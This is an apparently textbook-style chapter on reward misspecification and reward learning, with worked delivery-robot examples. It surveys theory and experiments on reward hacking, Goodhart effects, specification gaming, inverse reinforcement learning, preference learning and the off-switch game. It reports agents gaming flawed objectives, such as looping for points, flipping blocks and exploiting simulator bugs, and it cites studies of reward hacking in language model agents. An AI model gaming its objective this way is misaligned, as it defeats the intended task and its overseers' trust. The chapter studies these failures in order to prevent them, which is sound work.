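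### Omitted attributes that share a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this example. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible value. Utility rises with every attribute, but the attributes all draw on shared resources. The stated objective includes fewer than L of the attributes.

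Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one the objective includes, and score higher.

The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. In the effort example, care can't fall below zero, so the intended value never falls below 3.16. The second theorem gives two conditions under which utility ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns on every attribute typically satisfy the first condition.

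Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Setting all four to 5 gives a utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, which gives a utility of 14.1.

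The least realistic assumption is that the robot can convert any attribute into any other. A delivery robot can go faster by taking less care, but it gains nothing by making the building's air worse. The theorems also describe the limit that optimisation approaches if it continues indefinitely, and most training stops earlier. A designer can usefully ask what the robot could sacrifice to raise its score.

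Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold constant the attributes that the objective omits, so that any gain in the stated value is a real gain. In the effort example this would freeze the robot at its starting point, since all 10 units are already in use. The other is to keep updating the objective to include whichever attribute is worth most at the margin. At x = 1, more speed is worth 0.5 per unit and more care only 0.17, so an objective that includes only speed still works. At x = 5 both are worth 0.22, and the designer should stop the robot. The second remedy works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

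### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a higher stated return could ever come with a lower intended one. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward and badly on the intended objective. They call two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

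where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the intended reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, then scores 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the intended reward.

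Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite Markov decision process where policies can randomise freely, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This remains true when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered. But for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, there is always some unhackable proxy that does not rank them exactly as the intended reward does.

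The definition covers many harmless errors. In the dock example, the robot still takes the service corridor if the penalty for a close encounter is entered as 500 instead of 1,000. If a 110-second detour with no encounters is added, the rewards become hackable, because the correct reward ranks the detour above the lobby (−110 against −140) and the stated reward ranks it below (−110 against −90). An optimal robot would choose neither route. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their theorem shows that increasing the return on an imperfect reward is not safe in general, but it does not estimate how often harm follows or how bad it is.

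### Goodhart's law in small decision processes

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the intended return. They generated grids, trees and random decision processes with up to 512 states, drew intended and proxy rewards at random with varying degrees of similarity, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

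Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then moves along that side.

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Suppose the robot's scores for speed and care must satisfy 2 × speed + care ≤ 10. The intended value is speed plus care, and the stated value is speed alone. The robot starts with speed 1 and care 4, for an intended value of 5. It can raise speed to 3 without losing any care, which brings the intended value to 7. Past this limit, each further point of speed lowers care by two. At speed 5, care is 0 and the intended value is back to 5.

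Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the intended value starts to fall. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle they think possible between the stated and intended directions. With the reward scaled to length 1, training stops when the gain in stated reward per unit of distance moved drops below sin θ. In the example the true angle is 45°, and setting θ to that value gives a threshold of 0.71. The gain is 1 at first and 0.45 along the limit, so the rule stops the robot at speed 3, just before the intended value starts to fall. A designer who thought the angle was at most 20° would set the threshold at 0.34, and the robot would continue to speed 5.

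With a correct θ, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any intended reward within that angle might fall.

Designers don't write rewards at random, so 19.3% is a poor guide to how often their proxies fail. Visit frequencies also take a lot of computation in large environments. The hardest requirement is knowing θ, since a designer who doesn't know what the reward omits will rarely know how far off it is. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, which requires somebody who can recognise good behaviour even if they can't write it down.

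### Nine flawed rewards and stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do worse when trained on a flawed reward. They used four simulated tasks: steering a few self-driving cars among human drivers, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each flawed reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest, and scored the trained agents on the intended reward.

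| Task | Flaw in the stated reward | Intended reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
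| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Wrong weights caused a fall in one of four cases, while flaws that changed what the reward measured, or where it was measured, caused a fall in four of five. This fits the theory about omissions, but nine cases are too few to settle it.

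The sudden shifts came from changes in strategy. When the objective used average speed as a proxy for commuting time, small networks let a car on a slip road merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the slip road for good, so its passengers never got to work. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to brake.

They also varied forms of capability other than network size. When the traffic controller could choose its acceleration more finely, the intended reward fell, but the stated reward stayed about the same and so gave no warning. More infection testing in the pandemic task had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that underweights smooth movement first raised the intended reward and then lowered it, although the table shows no fall in intended reward when larger networks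 were trained on that same flawed reward.

A proxy can fail even when it is related to the intended reward. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two were positively correlated across runs, even after training. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one of five tests.

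They wrote these rewards to study failure, so five falls out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of the falls also depend on whose objective counts. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This counts as a fall because the intended reward was the total cost to a patient with little money, but a richer patient might prefer the larger network.

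Recent evidence on language models is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had a smaller gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never reached zero. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), however, found that hacking persisted as models grew to 14 billion parameters. Sudden shifts may also be easier to predict than they seemed in 2022, since *SimHack* (2026) reports predicting the onset of hacking before training, across several model sizes.

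### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A traffic planner chooses average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and requires the stated and intended rewards to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the stated reward produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the intended reward. It therefore takes more than the existence of two policies that the stated reward ranks in the wrong order.

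They prove that

intended gain ≥ (1/r) × [stated gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the rewards it receives. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's.

Suppose r is 0.8. If χ² is 1, a stated gain of 0.7 guarantees an intended gain of at least (0.7 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.125. But if the new policy spends all its time on something the base policy does 1% of the time, χ² is 99, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the stated gain exceeds about 6. Human drivers almost never stop on a slip road for good, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy that stops there is an improvement.

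The bound suggests subtracting a penalty for departing from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on three of Pan's tasks and on a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. They reversed the roles in the insulin task, so that health is the intended objective and the stated reward puts the cost of insulin first. The table gives the intended reward each policy earned, where higher is better.

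| Task | Base policy | Trained on the stated reward | Stated reward with penalty | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the stated reward alone did worse than the base policy on all four tasks, which supports Pan's finding that these proxies fail, though it doesn't retest the effect of network size. With the penalty, the same flawed rewards beat the base policy every time. In the pandemic task the improvement was small compared with what was possible, perhaps because good policies there look unlike the base policy. (On the tomato grid the penalised policy beat the one trained on the intended reward, so that training evidently missed the best policy.)

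The results in the penalty column use the penalty strength that worked best on the intended reward. A designer who can't measure the intended reward can't choose the strength this way or compute r. The method also needs an already acceptable base policy, which a robot in a new building may not have.

### Cases from a collection

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, draws on a collection of around 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its objective as written without doing what the designers intended. Three of these cases show different kinds of omission.

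In a Lego task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. The objective didn't specify which way up the block should be or where it should end up. If the two blocks are the same height, flipping scores about as well as stacking and is much easier. A weak optimiser could well find it first, so not every failure of this kind results from better optimisation.

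In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the agent was supposed to finish quickly and earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. The objective lacked a limit on repeated rewards, as did the one for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. The simulator was missing a fact about the physical world, and a real floor would presumably have stopped the robot, so the error seems to be in the model rather than the objective. Krakovna and colleagues count it as misspecification because they include the training environment in the task specification.

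Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most cases in the collection come from rewards that are too high for some transitions, and that correcting the rewards for only a few transitions may be enough to restore good behaviour. The Lego and boat cases fit this description.

The collection merges earlier lists with contributions from researchers, who are more likely to report a failure, such as a boat going in circles, than a robot that did its job. It doesn't count the rewards that worked, so we can't tell from it how common such failures are. It is also biased in the other direction, because people notice a flipped block at once but may never notice an omission that leaves the score high and the behaviour plausible. BIRD's raters found odd movements behind high scores only because they watched the clips.

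### How well proxies work under moderate optimisation

Many imperfect proxies still work. More than 80% of Karwowski's cases showed no rise and fall, and four of Pan's nine flawed rewards caused no drop as networks grew. In another Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the intended reward. Larger networks shot less but survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the score went up. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues also thought that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

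This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a disaster, and the effort example supports it up to x = 5. But it is hard to decide how much optimisation counts as moderate, because the safe amount depends on the intended objective: Karwowski's rule requires the angle θ, Laidlaw's penalty requires the correlation r, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer needs to know the marginal value of each attribute. A designer who has none of these can still ask people to judge behaviour at several stages of training, but the sudden shifts Pan found make good behaviour at one stage weak evidence about the next.

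The amount of optimisation can also change without anyone intending it. A delivery robot with a faster planner, finer motor control or better sensors can score higher on the same reward, including by exploiting whatever the reward left out. An engineer who makes such an upgrade should therefore check the robot's behaviour against the intended objective again, even though the reward has not changed.

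## Inferring the objective from people

A designer can fit an objective to what people do or say instead of writing it by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, such as the routes human couriers take through the building. *Preference learning* fits a reward to comparisons, such as a manager's judgement that one delivery went better than another. A *reward model* is a function fitted to people's judgements and then used as a reward.

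### Too many rewards explain the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and an observed policy π. The algorithm looks for a reward that makes π optimal. This is the inverse problem from control, moved to a Markov decision process. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards that meet this condition, which requires that for every state s and action a

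Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

If the reward is zero everywhere, every Q-value is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. The zero reward therefore explains any behaviour, including driving in circles.

Ruling out zero still leaves too many candidates. In the first dock example, the lobby takes 40 seconds with a 0.1 chance of a close encounter and the corridor takes 70 seconds, so the two routes tie when the penalty c is 300. A courier who always takes the corridor could have a c of 301 or a million.

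Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the features are seconds and encounters, and the couriers average 55 seconds and 0.05 encounters per delivery. A robot with the same averages scores −55 − 0.05c, where c is the penalty per encounter, so it matches the couriers' performance whatever c is, and nobody has to learn c. But many policies and mixtures of policies can produce the same averages, and matching them doesn't determine which one to use.

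### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the distribution over paths that matches the observed averages and otherwise favours no path over another. When each action has a certain result, this distribution is

P(path) = e^(reward of path) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The zero reward now predicts that couriers use every path equally often, so it fits badly if they don't.

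In the search example, the lobby saved 30 seconds but involved five close passes. Let a route's reward be −(α × seconds + β × passes), so that one pass is worth w = β/α seconds. If 73% of couriers take the corridor, it is 2.7 times as likely as the lobby, and its reward must be higher by 1:

5β − 30α = 1

Both α = 0.1 and β = 0.8 (w = 8) and α = 1 and β = 6.2 (w = 6.2) satisfy this. A second delivery, on which the lobby saves 60 seconds for the same five passes, distinguishes them, because the first pair of weights predicts that 12% of couriers will take the corridor and the second predicts that almost none will. If the couriers had been unanimous on both deliveries, the designer would have learned only a range for w.

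To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the observed feature averages with those predicted by the current weights, then adjusts each weight in proportion to the difference for its feature. At the best fit, the two sets of averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described roads and turns with 22 features, discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, and tried to predict 7,403 trips held out of the training data.

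| Source of the predicted route | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Costs learned from a junction-by-junction model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The third row assumes that drivers choose each turn according to the best route that follows it. Its predictions can differ from those of maximum entropy even when all routes are equally good. Suppose there are three such routes, two of which share their first turn. The third row's model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third. If real drivers split evenly among the three routes, fitting the third row's model would give higher rewards to the two routes that share a turn, while fitting maximum entropy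 would give all three the same reward.

The gain over the junction-by-junction model is small, and the study covers one group of professional drivers in one city. But the approach proved useful at a much larger scale when Google Maps later learned its route costs in a similar way.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People can often judge a delivery they couldn't have carried out themselves. In preference learning, they see two trajectories, A and B, and say which is better. The usual model of their answers is the Bradley–Terry formula:

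P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

where G is the return. When the returns are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers A. A difference of 1 in A's favour predicts 73% agreement, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 5 predicts more than 99%. With only two paths to choose from, the maximum-entropy formula gives the same probabilities. The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable, usually by minimising the sum of −log P over them.

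The formula also sets the scale of the reward. With a reward of −1 per second, it predicts that people would almost always prefer a delivery that took 30 seconds less. If only 88% of people prefer the faster delivery, the difference in return is 2 units, or about 0.07 units per second. When everyone agrees, the fit keeps improving as the difference in return grows, so the designer has to limit the size of the weights.

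The model is less plausible for short clips. Suppose one ten-second clip shows the robot driving towards the office and another shows it driving away. Both take ten seconds, so the model predicts that people will choose each equally often, although almost anyone would prefer the first. In a rival model, people compare *regret*, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In their 2025 paper on repairing rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that regret better fits people's judgements of partial trajectories, which is partly why they use complete ones.

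### What unlimited data would leave open

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. Under these assumptions, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how a reward could change without changing the data that people produce, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

| Data from one environment | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
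|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with random errors of a known form | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its average |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change on transitions the robot can't reach |
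| Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectory parts of any length | Any change on impossible transitions |

Whether an ambiguity in the reward matters depends on how the reward will be used. Shaping is harmless if the designer only wants an optimal policy. Moving reward between next states is also harmless in the building where the data came from, but it can change the best action elsewhere.

Suppose the correct reward subtracts 1,000 for each close encounter in the lobby. A second reward subtracts 100 for every lobby crossing, and a third subtracts 111 for every crossing *without* an encounter. If the chance of an encounter is 0.1, all three subtract an average of about 100 per crossing, so they predict identical behaviour in this building. The table shows the lobby's score under each reward in three buildings. The corridor always scores −70.

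| Chance of an encounter | 1,000 per encounter | 100 per crossing | 111 per crossing without an encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −60: lobby | −140: corridor | −149: corridor |
| 0.1 | −140: corridor | −140: corridor | −140: corridor |
| 0.9 | −940: corridor | −140: corridor | −51: lobby |

Although the third reward fits the couriers' behaviour in the original building perfectly, it sends the robot into the most crowded lobby. Nobody would write this reward by hand, but a fitting algorithm can return it unless the designer rules it out.

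Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If a method learns only from behaviour in one environment, and the transition probabilities change in enough states, almost any behaviour in the new environment can be optimal under the learned reward. The result requires rewards that may depend on the next state, as the encounter penalty does here. In this example, people could expose the mistake by comparing a crossing that had an encounter with one that didn't. But such comparisons still couldn't reveal the reward for something that never happens in the original building, such as meeting a wheelchair on a ramp.

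In theory, noisy comparisons are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. A consistent manager who prefers 70 seconds without an encounter to 40 seconds with one reveals only that c is above 30. If the manager's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, how often the manager errs also reveals how strong the preference is. This requires knowing the form of the errors, and real people may be inconsistent in other ways.

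### Choosing informative tasks

Observing people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that depend only on the state. Two such rewards make the same behaviour optimal in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Observing behaviour in a single task cannot narrow the candidate rewards that far, but an algorithm that chooses the tasks can get arbitrarily close.

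It does so by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of c. Suppose the designer knows that c lies between 0 and 1,000 and can vary how much time the lobby saves. If the chance of an encounter is 0.1, the lobby saves 50 seconds and the courier still takes the corridor, then c is at least 500. The next test uses a saving of 75 seconds. Ten tests narrow the range to about 1. The algorithm runs such a search for every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states.

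This requires couriers who always choose optimally and a designer who can arrange any task. When the tasks arrive in an order the designer can't control, Amin and colleagues instead bound how many times the robot will behave badly enough to need a correction. In the worst case, that number must grow at least in proportion to the number of unknown weights.

### Comparing imagined trajectories

Sampling many real trajectories for people to compare can be slow or dangerous, especially when the useful comparisons involve bad behaviour. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues presented EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which learns from preferences without running anything in the environment. It works as follows:

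1. One large language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. From a short task description and the code for the agent's observations, they agree on a small set of features, write each as a Python function and estimate the range of its total over a whole run.
2. EARS invents trajectories by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range.
3. Among pairs that differ in at most two features, it selects the one that the answers so far leave most uncertain.
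4. A judge says which of the two is better, and EARS adds the answer to its data. It repeats steps 2 to 4, then fits the weights.

In the pandemic task, for example, a question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules.

They tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks that Pan and colleagues used, with two target rewards for each. The main baseline was a language model that wrote the reward itself. It received either no description of the objective, a realistic one, or a very detailed one that another model wrote after reading the target reward's code. They measured alignment on 500 trajectories with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 for complete agreement. The table gives averages over three runs for four of the six targets.

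| Target reward | Model writes the reward from the very detailed description | EARS, with a model answering from the same description | EARS, with 2,000 simulated noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Insulin, health first | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, cost first | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

More detail often failed to help the model that wrote rewards directly. When the insulin target put health first, the model scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the very detailed one, but results varied too much between runs to tell these scores apart. The detailed description for the pandemic target quantified the trade-offs, equating a one-percentage-point rise in critical cases with the strictest lockdown, but the model still scored only 0.58. Detail did help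 when the target was just average speed, raising the score from 0.67 to 1.00.

EARS did not solve every case either. On a traffic target that combined speed, following distance and gentle acceleration, EARS scored 0.20 and direct writing scored 0.17 with the very detailed description.

The comparison between the first two columns is more convincing, because both methods start from the same text. The simulated answers in the last column came from a function that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had fitted to the target's ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring, which may make EARS look better than it is. They also didn't train policies on the learned rewards, so the scores don't show how the remaining errors would affect a trained policy. Nor did they put the questions to people, who might struggle to compare imagined trajectories, some of which are physically impossible.

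### Repairing a hand-written reward

A designer who already has a reward may not want to discard it. The 2025 method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the original reward and learns a correction g for each transition:

repaired reward = original reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and asks people for preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, which needn't be good. It then refits g to these preferences using the Bradley–Terry formula and two extra penalties. The first keeps g close to zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The second keeps g close to zero on the preferred trajectory in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly.

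The second penalty matters because there are two ways to reverse a ranking. With c = 100, the delivery robot's reward gives −140 to a 40-second delivery with an encounter and −200 to a 200-second delivery without one. If a manager prefers the slow delivery, the reward could be corrected by adding a bonus for slowness or by subtracting more for the encounter. PBRR favours subtracting more for the encounter, on the assumption that most faulty rewards are too high for bad behaviour. It relaxes both penalties in later rounds in case this assumption is wrong.

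The tests used the same three tasks and the tomato-watering grid, with preferences simulated from the true reward. After two rounds, PBRR had produced clearly better policies than every alternative on three of the four tasks, and on traffic it matched learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten all the alternatives on every task. Removing the two extra penalties made the results worse and less stable. PBRR also did well on the insulin task, where the original reward scored good treatment too low rather than bad treatment too high.

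These averages come from three training runs per method. On the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward continued for longer than it had in PBRR.

Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof assumes that judgements are error-free and based on regret, while the simulated judges compared returns and made random errors.

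### Copying the demonstrator

*Imitation learning* needs no reward. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, in which the designer trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded state. This can be enough if the task never changes, because an agent that has seen the optimal policy once can repeat it, as Amin and colleagues point out. But imitation takes the demonstrator's behaviour as its standard. If couriers cut through the lobby when they are late, a robot that copies them will do so too, and its training won't mark this as a mistake. Like a robot rewarded for following a fixed policy, it may also have learned nothing useful for when the corridor closes. In the PBRR tests, three of the four reference policies were clones of expert treatment, human driving or real pandemic strategies, and the policies trained on repaired rewards outperformed them all.

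### What the designer still specifies

Fitting a reward to people replaces some of the designer's choices but leaves others, including the features, which determine which rewards the algorithm can find. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the features in EARS with the raw variables that the agent observes, its alignment scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin target and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. A short list of features can also rule out absurd candidates, such as the penalty for crossing a lobby without an encounter. But the algorithm can't learn a weight for the fire door if the list omits it, however many comparisons people make.

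The designer also chooses a model of how people make choices, which determines what the algorithm infers from a mistake. A courier who has never heard of the service corridor will always take the lobby, and an algorithm that assumes the choice was informed will infer that close encounters hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or random in exactly the way these models assume.

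The discount factor also affects the inference. Suppose a courier leaves with one parcel, worth 10, rather than wait 69 seconds for a second. With γ = 0.99 per second, anything received after the wait counts for half, so the second parcel could be worth almost as much as the first. With no discounting and no penalty for time, the same choice implies that the second parcel has negative value. EARS used no discounting in these experiments.

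Finally, the designer decides whom to ask. Suppose 88% of couriers prefer a fast delivery through the lobby, and 88% of visitors prefer a slow one through the corridor. If equal numbers of each answer, a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers gives the two deliveries the same return, which matches neither group's preferences. If three times as many couriers as visitors answer, the model predicts a 69% preference for the lobby, even though the preferences within each group are unchanged.

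## Leaving the objective uncertain

A robot usually optimises its reward as if it were certainly correct, whether a designer wrote the reward or fitted it to people's judgements. The robot could instead treat the reward as evidence about the intended objective and consider other objectives that fit the same evidence.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer picks a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The reward is therefore weak evidence about anything those environments lacked. In the paper's example, the designer expects a robot to encounter only grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which the designer did not consider when choosing the reward.

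They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward the better it works in training:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the value, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

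If the designer preferred grass to dirt, a penalty for grass would have produced bad behaviour in training, so the penalty is good evidence about grass. But the training environment had no lava, so V is the same whether lava is harmless or deadly, and the robot's probabilities for lava do not change.

Suppose that crossing the lava saves 4 steps worth 1 each, and that the robot thinks the lava is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a penalty of 20. The expected gain from crossing is 4 − 0.5 × 20 = −6, so the robot goes round. A robot that took the reward literally would treat the missing penalty as zero and cross for a gain of 4. The 20 and the equal probabilities belong to the *prior*, the probabilities the robot starts with, which somebody has to supply because they aren't in the written reward. If the prior probability of harm were below 0.2, the robot would cross.

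The robots in the paper were more cautious than this calculation would make them. They drew a sample of possible rewards and chose the route with the best worst case, so even a small chance of harm could keep them off the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good things that are unfamiliar, such as a giant pot of gold.

They tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In one test, the robot had a feature for lava, but the stated reward carried no information about its weight. In another, two sensors always indicated the same kind of ground during training, but for lava one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. In the hardest tests, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square.

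Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. When the sensors disagreed, the robots using inverse reward design headed for a target that both sensors recognised. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The researchers drew some of the test rewards at random and set the others themselves, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of errors that the formula assumes. The inference also takes a lot of computation, because the exact calculation has to work out the behaviour that would result from each reward the designer might have written.

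### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, the robot can go on learning about the objective while it works. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot has only a prior over θ, which it updates as it watches what the person does and says. Russell notes that, unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, the robot's presence affects the person's behaviour. Somebody might take an exaggerated detour to show the robot which area to avoid, and the robot should interpret this as teaching.

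If the robot could never learn more about θ, its uncertainty would not affect its calculation of expected reward. A robot that thinks the penalty for lava is equally likely to be 0 or 20 acts just like one that is certain it is 10. Russell points out that this averaging fails once the robot can get further evidence. Suppose it can ask about the lava for a penalty of 1. Half the time it learns that lava is harmless and saves 4 steps, and otherwise it goes round. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, compared with 0 for going round at once. A robot that is certain the penalty is 10 has no reason to ask.

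### The off-switch calculation

The same reasoning can give a robot a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose the delivery robot is considering a route through a crowded lobby. It estimates that this is worth +10 to the building manager with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

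0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the manager knows which case is true and chooses correctly, the robot proceeds only in the good case, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The advantage of 4 comes from the 0.4 chance of avoiding a loss of 10. It depends on the manager deciding whether to press the switch based on the route's value. If lightning shut the robot down 40% of the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and acting at once would be better.

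Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses correctly. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer whether the action is good, and vanishes when it is certain.

| Robot's probability that the route is good | Act at once | Wait for a manager who never errs | Wait for a manager who errs 10% of the time |
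|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

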